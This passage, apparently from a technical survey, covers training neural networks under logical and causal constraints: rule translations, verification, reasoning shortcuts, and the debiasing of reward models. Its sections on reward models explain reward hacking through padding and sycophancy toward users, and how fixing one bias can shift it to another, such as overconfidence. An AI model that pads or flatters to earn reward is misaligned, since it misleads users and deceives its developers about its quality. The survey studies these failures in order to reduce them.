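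| Method | Accuracy on all digits | Rule satisfied | Upside-down image not read as 9 | Image read as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 0% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | 98.8% | 98.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

About a tenth of the images are sixes, so an accuracy of 89.3% means the DL2 network got nearly all the other digits right and every six wrong. It satisfied the rule on 91.3% of the sixes, always by failing to read the upside-down image as a 9. Anyone who checked only how often the network satisfied the rule would have thought DL2 had worked. Four other published methods also never predicted a 6.

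The remedy starts from the fact that "if P, then Q" means the same as "not P, or Q". Li and colleagues give each part a cost and use a weighted average,

τ × cost(not P) + (1 − τ) × cost(Q).

Training adjusts τ, which lies between 0 and 1, along with the network, so the weight gradually moves to the part that is easier to satisfy. Labelled nines teach the network what a 9 looks like, which presumably makes it harder to avoid classifying an upside-down 6 as a 9. The weight then moves to Q, and the network learns to predict 6. Li and colleagues also replace the fixed penalty weight with one that rises automatically as violations shrink.

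The benefit carried over to digits from another collection, where their network was 80.2% accurate, close to the 82.1% of a network trained with all the labels. The DL2 network reached only 69.9%, below the 75.4% of the network trained without the rule.

This method makes empty satisfaction less likely but does not prevent it. The loss is zero if either part holds, so a network that never detects a pedestrian still satisfies the braking rule. The weight can also move towards the wrong part. With p = 0.6 and b = 0.2, "no pedestrian" has a loss of 0.6 and "brake" has a loss of 0.8, so the weight would move towards "no pedestrian". Only labelled pedestrians in the training data would counteract this.

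### Choosing a translation

The product p × (1 − b) is one of several ways to translate the braking rule. Łukasiewicz logic penalises the amount by which *p* exceeds *b*, here 0.7. Gödel logic treats the rule as fully true if *b* is at least as large as *p*, and otherwise gives it a truth value of *b*, so the penalty here is 0.8. The slope of this penalty pushes only towards braking, although the penalty would still disappear if *p* fell below *b*.

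Most rules have several parts, so the translations of "and" and "or" matter too. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) compares existing translations with a new one, QLL. In the table, *a* and *b* are the values of statements A and B.

| Translation | Scale | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0 (false) to 1 (true) | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
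| Łukasiewicz | 0 (false) to 1 (true) | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) |
| Product | 0 (false) to 1 (true) | ab | a + b − ab |
| DL2 | 0 (true) upwards | a + b | ab |
| QLL | Negative (true) to positive (false) | (1/k) ln(eᵏᵃ + eᵏᵇ) | −(1/k) ln(e⁻ᵏᵃ + e⁻ᵏᵇ) |

Suppose A has a truth value of 0.5 and B has a truth value of 0.3. Gödel logic gives "A and B" the value 0.3, and raising A doesn't change it. Łukasiewicz logic gives 0, and a small increase in either value doesn't change it. Product logic gives 0.15, which increases if either value does. DL2's loss also depends on both values, but it stays at zero once the rule holds, so it doesn't show during training when a rule is close to failing.

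In QLL, the loss keeps falling below zero as a rule is satisfied by a wider margin. The number *k* determines how closely the loss for "and" follows the loss of the worse of its two parts. If the parts have losses of 2 and 1, k = 1 gives a combined loss of 2.31, with 73% of the slope on the worse part and 27% on the other. With k = 5, the combined loss is 2.001 and over 99% of the slope is on the worse part.

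Because QLL is smooth, it gives "A and A" a loss that is (ln 2)/*k* higher than the loss for A, although the two should be equal. If *k* = 5 and two true statements each have a loss of −0.1, "A and B" gets a loss of about 0.04, which counts as false. The error disappears only as *k* grows without limit. Some defect of this kind is unavoidable, because Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no way of combining two numbers can simultaneously leave a repeated statement unchanged, give the same result however the statements are grouped, and always respond to both parts.

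### Resisting an attack and passing verification

Flinkow and colleagues tested whether a rule holds for an image and for every slightly altered version in which each pixel changes by up to a set amount. They used two measures. Resistance to attack is the share of test images for which an automated search fails to find an altered version that breaks the rule. The search follows the slope of a loss towards larger violations. Verified satisfaction is the share for which a solver proves that no such version exists. The solver stops after 30 seconds, so some cases remain undecided.

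In the clothing test, an item of clothing must score higher in its true class than in any footwear class, and the reverse holds for footwear. In the digit test, the correct digit must have the highest score. The STL translation is adapted from a logic for signals that change over time.

| Test and translation | Accuracy | Resists attack using its own loss | Resists attack using the QLL loss | Verified | Undecided |
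|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, no rule | 87.4% | – | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| Clothing, DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| Clothing, STL | 87.2% | 99.8% | 56.2% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| Clothing, QLL | 85.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
| Digits, no rule | 97.6% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Digits, DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Digits, Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
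| Digits, QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | Same attack | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The solver found a violation for 99.6% of the images it checked on the Gödel network, although this network appears to be the most reliable of the digit networks when attacked using its own loss. The Gödel loss is flat wherever the rule holds, so that attack had no slope to follow. Attacking the same network with the QLL loss reduced its resistance from 94.7% to 0.3%.

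QLL was clearly better on these two rules, but the paper overstates its advantage by claiming that it verifies "substantially" more cases on every rule. QLL and STL tied at 93.4% on the rule that the correct digit's score must exceed a fixed value. That rule contains no "and" or "or", so the two translations are the same. On the rule that a network must not report two opposite faces of a die as visible, the best QLL setting reached 82.9% and the best STL setting 82.4%. QLL also reduced accuracy by one or two points, and its verified rate in the digit test had a standard deviation of 23 points across five training runs. Verification took almost nine days of computing, even though the networks were deliberately tiny.

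These results cast doubt on success measured by attacks alone. In an earlier paper from the same group, *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained a network to steer a gliding drone along a line. One rule required the drone to pitch up if it was just above the line, moving fast and quickly pitching down. An ordinary network broke this rule under every attack, while a network trained with DL2 satisfied it 95.3% of the time. However, the DL2 network's typical steering error was 10% of the controller's output range, compared with 3% for the ordinary network. They did not check the rule with a solver, so the true pass rate may be lower.

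Random testing is even less reliable. In the same paper, a digit network trained without a rule satisfied a robustness rule on 85.6% of randomly altered images, but on only 0.5% of images altered by an attack.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A solver could prove that a car brakes whenever its network reports a pedestrian, but this would not prove that the network reports a pedestrian when there is one.

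Russell Stewart and Stefano Ermon encountered an early version of this problem in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge* (2017). In their images of video-game characters, Mario was always present when Peach was, and they used this rule to train two networks to detect Peach and Mario without labels. Networks that always output "yes" satisfy the rule, so Stewart and Ermon added terms to the loss to discourage trivial solutions. The networks then learned to detect both characters.

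The rule alone also permits a subtler error. An image without Mario cannot contain Peach either, so the "Peach" network could detect the absence of Mario, and the "Mario" network the absence of Peach. They would obey the rule on every image, but each would give the wrong answer whenever an image showed both characters or neither.

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) define a reasoning shortcut as a case in which a system predicts the answers accurately and follows the rules, but gives its internal concepts the wrong meaning. In the systems they study, a neural network first turns an image into concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and a logical stage then derives the answer, such as "stop". The training data usually contain only the answers, because labelling every concept is expensive.

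One of their examples is addition. Suppose the training data consist of images of a 4 and a 5 with the total 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the total 5. A network could read all four digits correctly, but it could also read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit the data and only one is correct. Adding an example with two images of a 2 and the total 4 would settle how to read a 2, and therefore a 3, provided the network reads every 2 the same way.

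In the driving example, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise may go. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and vice versa still gives the right answer in every possible scene, so more examples of the same kind would not correct it.

To see why, write *f* for the network that finds the concepts, f\* for the correct reading, and β for the logical stage. Even perfect training ensures only that

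β(f(x)) = β(f\*(x))

for every training input *x*. If β gives the same answer for different sets of concepts, a sufficiently flexible network can swap one set for another without affecting the loss. In the driving example, β gives "stop" for a pedestrian, a red light or both, so the answer "stop" does not reveal which of them was there.

Marconato and colleagues point out that reasoning shortcuts do no harm if people only want accurate, rule-abiding answers under the original conditions. They become dangerous when people use the learned concepts for something else. If a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights is put in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when people are in the road. The network's explanations are also wrong, because it would report stopping for a red light when it had stopped for a person. Formal verification has the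 same weakness, since a proof about the "pedestrian" concept applies to whatever the network has learned to label that way.

### Symmetries in the rules

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) look for shortcuts before training. Their program searches for every assignment of concepts to a network's outputs that satisfies the rules. If only the correct assignment satisfies them, no shortcut exists.

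They trace many shortcuts to symmetries, which are rearrangements of the concepts that keep the rules satisfied. Swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" in the driving rule is one. Another example uses the digits 0 to 3, where the network learns only that a 0 and a 3 add up to 3, and that a 1 and a 2 do as well. If it must also read each digit as a different number, it can read the 0 in four ways, each of which fixes the 3, and then the 1 in two ways, each of which fixes the 2. That makes eight assignments, seven of them wrong.

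Labelling a 1 for the network also determines how it classifies a 2. Two assignments then remain, the correct one and one that swaps 0 and 3. (The paper's introduction says that four remain, but its appendix correctly lists two.) A second label, for a 0 or a 3, leaves only the correct assignment. No rule connects the pair 1 and 2 with the pair 0 and 3, so a label in one pair can leave the other ambiguous.

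Ruling out swaps is not enough to prevent shortcuts. For example, the rules might require the second of three symbols to be one more than the first, and the third to be one more than the second, with 0 following 2. The readings 0, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 all satisfy these rules. Swapping any two values would break a rule, but adding one to all three would not. Labelling one symbol is enough to prevent this shortcut, because the rules then determine the other two.

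Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is co-NP-complete, as is checking whether a ReLU network is monotonic. Even so, the program took about half a second on the largest tasks, where it stopped after finding 10,000 assignments. The table shows the results for eight benchmark tasks. "One-to-one" means that each output must stand for a different concept. The last column gives the number of outputs whose meaning the researchers had to fix to remove all the shortcuts when they did not impose the one-to-one requirement.

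| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if one-to-one | Outputs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (digits) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (digits) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (digits) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math (digits) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | At least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | At least 10,000 | 5,759 | About 7, in 80% of runs |
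| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | Repair failed |

For the visual logic and driving tasks, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight artificial training examples. Real training data could rule out many of these shortcuts.

### What the remedies cost

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. For the digit tasks, fixing only one or two outputs is enough, but for Kandinsky and BDD-OIA the researchers had to fix every output, so the rules saved no labelling. In this analysis, fixing an output also settles its meaning completely, whereas a real network would need enough labelled images to learn that meaning.

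The failure on SDD-OIA may come from how Takemura and colleagues set up the task. They attribute it to weak rules, which let each label eliminate too few assignments. But each step of their method settles an output that was still ambiguous, so 21 steps should always be enough for 21 outputs, and they allowed 100.

A second approach needs no extra labels. In another 2026 paper, Takemura and Inoue encourage a one-to-one match between outputs and concepts. They use differentiable logic programming, which carries out logical inference through matrix operations that training can adjust. The table suggests that a one-to-one match would, at best, remove every shortcut in two tasks and all but one of the 35 in MNIST-EvenOdd, but leave at least 10,000 in each driving task. A network could still swap pedestrians and red lights, because that swap is itself one-to-one.

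Andolfi and Giunchiglia proposed in 2025 that networks use prototypes alongside the rules to base their concepts on the right evidence. A prototype is a typical example of a concept. A person in the road looks more like other pedestrians than like a red light, so comparing images can distinguish the two concepts when the rule alone can't. Someone still has to provide correct examples, and the comparison has to depend on the object rather than the background.

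Training on several tasks can also help a network distinguish concepts that one task treats alike. If the car's training included the ambulance rule, with examples of ambulances passing red lights but stopping for pedestrians, confusing red lights with pedestrians would produce wrong answers. This requires data from emergencies, which may be harder to collect than labels. Marconato and colleagues conclude that preventing shortcuts without a lot of labelling is still an open problem.

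If the shortcuts remain, it would help to have a network that shows when it is unsure about a concept. The common assumption that concepts are independent makes this difficult. Suppose the input is enough to establish that the correct answer is "stop", but not whether the reason is a pedestrian or a red light, and the network gives each a probability of 50%. If the logical stage treats the two as independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Training pushes this towards 100%, which the network can reach only by becoming certain of one of the two concepts, even though the input does not show which is present.

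Van Krieken and colleagues analysed this effect in 2025. A network that predicts combinations of concepts can avoid it by assigning 50% probability to "pedestrian only" and 50% to "red light only". The probability of stopping is then 100%, and the output still shows that the reason is uncertain. Another option, which takes more computation, is to train several networks and treat disagreement about the concepts as a warning.

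## Causal constraints on language models and reward models

Each method so far applied its constraint at a specific place, such as a column for asthma or a named output for "pedestrian". A language model receives text as a sequence of word fragments, with no column for an answer's length or flattery, so a programmer can't mask flattery out or fix its slope. The programmer has to supply the knowledge through pairs of texts that differ in one respect, through the network's internal representation of a text, or through swaps of activations (the numbers that a network's units produce) between inputs.

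### Changing only what should not matter

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the requirement. Let Z be an attribute that should not affect the output, and let X(z) be the text as it would have read if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A network f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

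For example, a network that judges whether restaurant reviews are favourable should give the same output if "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food".

Real data rarely contain both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues looked for a consequence of invariance that we can observe in ordinary data. They found that this consequence depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

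A film reviewer writes the text to explain a rating, so the rating causes the text. Suppose 80% of comedy reviews and 40% of horror reviews are favourable. A network that ignores genre and classifies every review correctly will still produce favourable outputs more often for comedies. Requiring equal outputs for the two genres would penalise this network for correct outputs. The correct test compares reviews with the same true rating and checks that their outputs do not depend on genre.

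With votes for helpfulness, the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading. Suppose sentiment should not matter, but book reviews tend to be cheerful and also collect votes easily. Among reviews that readers voted helpful, a gloomy one is less likely to be about a book, so it probably had to be better written to earn its votes. A network that judges only the writing would score the gloomy reviews higher within that group. Here the correct test compares all cheerful reviews with all gloomy ones, assuming that good writing is equally common in both. (If the association comes from how someone selected the data and not from a common cause, the comparison within groups can be the correct one again.)

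Either test can become a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Veitch and colleagues tried both penalties on product reviews in which the label caused the text. They planted a meaningless marker in common words, and flipping it changed, at best, 1.4% of predictions with the correct penalty and 2.8% with the wrong one. On reviews without a planted marker, the wrong penalty made the network more sensitive to the irrelevant attribute than it was with no penalty.

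Passing the correct test does not prove invariance, because the test compares groups of texts while the definition concerns each text.

### How a small preference for padding grows

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and usually fit the scores r with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(people prefer answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

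The language model is then trained to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving far from its original behaviour. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose someone asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. The plain answer is "100°C", while the padded answer praises the question and gives the same fact three times. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time, the fitted score of the padded answer is ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49 higher. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the padded answer's probability relative to the plain one's by e^4.9, or over 130. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

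Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that longer answers accounted for most of the increase in reward during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement over models that had only learned to imitate good answers.

### Comparing short answers with long ones

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the MMD penalty to reward models. They choose an irrelevant attribute, such as length, sort the answers into bins by that attribute, and add

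λ × Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

to the ordinary loss, summing over all pairs of bins. The unconditional version compares all the answers in each bin. The conditional version makes separate comparisons among the answers people preferred and among those they rejected.

Neither version compares the two answers about boiling water with each other. The plain answer could score 1 and the padded one 2, as long as the scores for some other question were reversed. The penalty removes an overall bonus for length, but longer answers can still get a bonus on one kind of question if another kind offsets it.

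Their test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, shows why the choice of version matters. In each prompt, the user suggested an answer. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected one in the rest. An ideal reward model that gives correct responses 1 and wrong ones 0 would therefore average 0.8 for responses with the phrase and 0.2 for those without. The unconditional penalty would penalize the ideal model for this difference, but the conditional one would not. That probably explains much of the difference in the first row of the table.

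| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where all 50 sampled answers contain the phrase | 92.67% | 62.64% | 19.78% |
| Bias from mentions of price in Yelp reviews (0 is best) | 18.88 | 6.86 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy on film reviews that mention comedy | 75.78% | 89.45% | 56.35% |
| Effect of race, gender and age on decisions (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

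The sycophancy test measured only whether a model repeated the stock phrase "Yes, you are right", not whether it agreed with false claims. The user's suggestion was correct in every prompt, so the phrase was always true. A model that used the phrase in 49 of its 50 answers would also have counted as a success.

The conditional penalty reduced accuracy on film reviews by up to 21 percentage points. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off for later work. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) suspect that a training run may have failed, because some of the ordinary models in the same tests did worse than guessing.

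### Naming what should matter instead

The MMD penalty works only on attributes that someone has named and measured. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduces CROME, a method that tries to avoid this limitation by starting from the attributes that should matter. It assumes that an answer's true quality depends only on these attributes, and that this dependence stays the same across annotators and answer writers.

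A large language model first lists the attributes relevant to a question, such as accuracy and clarity. It then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one of them. For the boiling water question, it might change 100°C to 90°C. The reward model then has to score the original above the altered copy.

CROME also takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. Both answers are now worthless, so the reward model should score them equally, however much they differ in length or style. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for such a tie is

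−½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)].

This is lowest, at 0.69, when Δ = 0, and rises to 0.81 at Δ = 1 and 1.13 at Δ = 2. (The paper's formula for the total loss subtracts this term, which would drive the scores apart. The sign is presumably a misprint.)

| Approach | What it requires of the plain and padded answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The gap that best fits people's choices |
| Counterfactual invariance | Equal scores |
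| Unconditional MMD penalty | No direct comparison; short and long answers must have the same overall spread of scores |
| Conditional MMD penalty | The same, separately among preferred and rejected answers |
| CROME | Equal scores when attached to an unrelated question, and a lower score for a copy with an error |

A reward model could satisfy all of CROME's ties by detecting that neither answer fits the question, and still reward padding when the answers do fit. This is similar to how an if-then rule is satisfied whenever its condition is false.

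The tests suggest that the ties still help. On the RewardBench benchmark, reward models pick the better of two answers. In the best configuration, CROME was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary model and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that mixes answers from different prompts. Most of the gain came from questions about safety and reasoning. When Srivastava and colleagues used the reward models to choose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, with no preference in the rest.

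CROME and RRM were also tested on examples whose wording or format had been changed without changing their meaning. CROME beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy still fell by about 20% from the original examples, compared with about 22% for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to wording and format remained.

### When an edit changes too much

Training on edited pairs works only if the edits change the right thing. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) studied pairs made by hand, in which people had turned favourable film reviews into unfavourable ones and vice versa, changing no more than necessary. A simple classifier trained on the original reviews had learned to associate "horror" with unfavourable reviews and "romance" with favourable ones. After editing, each word appeared with both labels, so neither helped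 much in predicting the label.

On Amazon reviews, classifiers trained on the human edits were 5% to 21.5% more accurate than classifiers trained on automatic rewrites.

Language models have since become much better at rewriting, but Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that imperfect rewrites can still badly distort estimates of what a reward model responds to. For example, a language model that removes padding may also correct the grammar, so the change in score reflects both edits. They therefore use one rewrite to remove the padding and a second to put it back, then compare the scores of the two rewritten versions. Both versions have the rewriter's grammar, so much of the effect of correcting the grammar cancels out.

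This problem is one reason CROME uses unrelated questions. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase, but paraphrasing can accidentally change the content. Attaching an existing pair of answers to another question requires no rewriting. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, but ties that relied on rewriting did best when the wording changed.

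Srivastava and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a relevant attribute never changes an irrelevant one. They show that, under these assumptions, the number of training examples needed grows only slowly with the number of irrelevant attributes, even if nobody has named them. But they also point out that making an answer clearer may change its length. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that methods like CROME and the MMD penalty typically lack rigorous guarantees.

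Edited pairs can also be used to test reward models. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a measure of how much a reward model's preference changes when an edit alters only the format, length or tone of the preferred answer. The measure is set to zero when no valid edit is available, so an attribute that can't be edited cleanly looks as harmless as one that has no effect on the preference.

### Removing a direction from the representation

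A third option is to edit the network's representation of the text. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, take pairs of concise and wordy answers, record the reward model's last internal layer for each, and subtract the average for concise answers from the average for wordy ones. After scaling to length 1, the result is a direction p that roughly represents wordiness. They then replace each representation h with

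h − (p · h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. If h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). This is the closest equivalent of cutting an input's connections, but it removes only what lies along that one direction.

Removing the direction worked well for length. In an older reward model, it reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, and the models now sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Removing the direction reduced this bias too.

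The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly by itself, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models favoured the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this preference without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other harm. Agreeing with someone is sometimes correct, so agreement, unlike padding, is not an irrelevant attribute.

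Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming attributes. They split the representation into a "causal" part, which determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. They use a second network to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training makes this prediction as difficult as possible. They report better accuracy and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

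It is unclear why this would separate causes from spurious correlations. If people tend to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices. Training would then push length out of the non-causal part and could keep it in the causal part. A further penalty limits how much information the causal part holds, which may explain the reduced sensitivity to length.

### Pressure on the attributes nobody named

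Constraining one attribute can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a current reward model, subtracting a penalty for each token (word fragment) in an answer. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

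The likely reason is that a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" makes an answer longer, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage.

This experiment used a simple length penalty, so it does not show that the MMD penalty or CROME would fail similarly. However, Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies, including these two, and found that none had reported enough to rule out such a failure. A later evaluation of CROME measured answer length and how often the model refused harmless requests, but not confidence. The refusal rate rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

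Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere. A language model produces different answers after training, and the new bias may appear only in those. They recommend training a language model against the repaired reward model, or using that reward model to choose among many answers, and then measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, although this only detects bias in the attributes measured.

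*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard training against a reward model increased the differences between language models' responses to prompts that varied only in irrelevant demographic details, partly because the reward model's scores were sensitive to those details. Tests with fixed answer options missed failures that appeared when the models wrote freely. Training on matched pairs of prompts reduced the differences and kept most of the gain in helpfulness.

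### Swapping activations between inputs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, constrain a network's internal computation. An expert writes a causal model of the task as a small program and assigns each of its intermediate variables to a group of units in the network. In interchange intervention training, the network processes two inputs, a "base" and a "source". One group's activations from the source run replace its activations in the base run, and the network finishes its calculation. Swapping the corresponding variable's value in the program gives the correct output, and training adjusts the network to match it.

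Their smallest example is a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two internal units compute

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is positive. It is right for all four possible inputs. In the causal model, h₁ should stand for the first input and h₂ for the second. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swap h₁. The causal model now has two ones and outputs "true". The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs "false".

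Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 gave the wrong output. After one training step on this example, all 32 were right. The stray weights of 0.05 remained but were too small to change any output.

A harder task used a grid of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The training data left out certain digits in certain positions, such as a 2 in the top right, and the test consisted of the missing cases.

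| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Also predicting each digit from its units | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Pasting digits from one image into another | 99.4% | 90.9% |
| Interchange intervention training | 99.6% | 93.9% |
| Interchange intervention training, also predicting each digit | 99.6% | 96.0% |
| Interchange intervention training, without swaps between positions | 99.4% | 0.1% |

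The last row shows that the method failed without swaps between positions, which taught the network that a 2 means the same thing wherever it appears. Pasting images conveys similar knowledge and worked almost as well, without access to the network's internal units.

The advantage of interchange intervention training over changing the training data is clearer inside the network. Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Both approaches gave nearly perfect answers, but only interchange intervention training made the internal units take on the roles in the causal model, which matters to anyone using that model to explain the network. If the training loss reaches zero for every pair of inputs, the explanation is guaranteed to be correct at the level of the causal model, though in practice the loss rarely gets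 that low.

The method also addresses reasoning shortcuts, because a unit that stands for the wrong concept would give wrong outputs after some swaps. However, the program needs the true value of each intermediate variable, and in the digit task it looked up the label of every digit.

The expert also has to decide which units should represent which variable. Geiger and colleagues found that some choices of layer did not work, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to diabetes, notes that different assignments can give different results. Above all, someone has to write the causal model. This is feasible for a puzzle with four digits, but for a reward model, the program would have to calculate how good any answer is. Developers who could write such a program would have little need to learn the scores from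 people's choices.

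## When the causal knowledge is unstable, incomplete or wrong

The methods so far take an expert's causal knowledge as given and make a network obey it. The usual reason for trusting that knowledge more than other patterns in the data is a worst-case argument. This argument requires that the expert know every direct cause of the outcome and that the mechanism producing the outcome stay the same. Real applications often do not meet these conditions.

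### The worst-case argument

Suppose that the inputs include every direct cause of an outcome Y, and that anyone may intervene on any input, by any amount, but never on Y itself. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, summarise the standard result. The true causal relationship is then the predictor that minimises

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))],

where Q runs over all the distributions that such interventions can produce and ℓ is the loss. Any predictor that relies on something other than the causes is vulnerable, because an intervention can move that input as far as it likes.

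A simpler version of the earlier example of a faulty instrument shows what this protection costs. Let

Y = X + e and S = Y + u,

where e and u are independent noises with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. X causes Y, and S is an effect of Y, such as an instrument reading. Predicting Y from X alone leaves the error e, so the mean squared error is 1 whatever happens to X or S. The best predictor that uses both is (X + S)/2. It leaves the error (e − u)/2, which has a mean square of 0.5.

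If a fault adds d to every reading of S, the second predictor's error becomes 0.5 + d²/4. The causal predictor has the lower error only when d exceeds about 1.41.

There is also a compromise. If S gets a weight of w and X gets 1 − w, the worst error for faults of up to D is

(1 − w)² + w²(1 + D²),

which is lowest at w = 1/(2 + D²). For faults of up to 2 units, the best weight is 1/6. The error is then 0.83 at worst and 0.72 without a fault, so this predictor beats the causal one in both cases. *Anchor regression* (2018) develops a method on this principle, which protects against interventions up to a chosen size. *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) describes ordinary regression and the causal coefficient as the two ends of a spectrum. Ignoring S completely is the best policy only if there is no limit to how far S can move.

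The argument also assumes that nothing disturbs Y. Suppose an unrecorded factor directly raises Y by c. The causal predictor's inputs don't reflect this change, so its error becomes 1 + c². S rises along with Y, so the predictor that uses S has an error of only 0.5 + c²/4. With c = 2, the errors are 5 and 1.5.

### Sixteen tasks with real shifts

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal predictors transfer better in practice. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set came divided into groups, so they could train a model on some groups and test it on others. In the diabetes task, for instance, the groups differed by race.

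They sorted the features after consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. They classed a feature as causal if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected it. For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and past smoking. The "arguably causal" features included these and any others that plausibly affected the outcome, even if the outcome might also affect them. Obesity was only arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can change a person's weight. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal, meaning effects of diabetes.

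| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees, ordinary neural networks, neural networks designed for tabular data, and several methods designed to handle distribution shift. In the eight tasks with enough training groups, they also tested methods that search for relationships shared by all groups, such as invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The main results are based on about 42,000 models.

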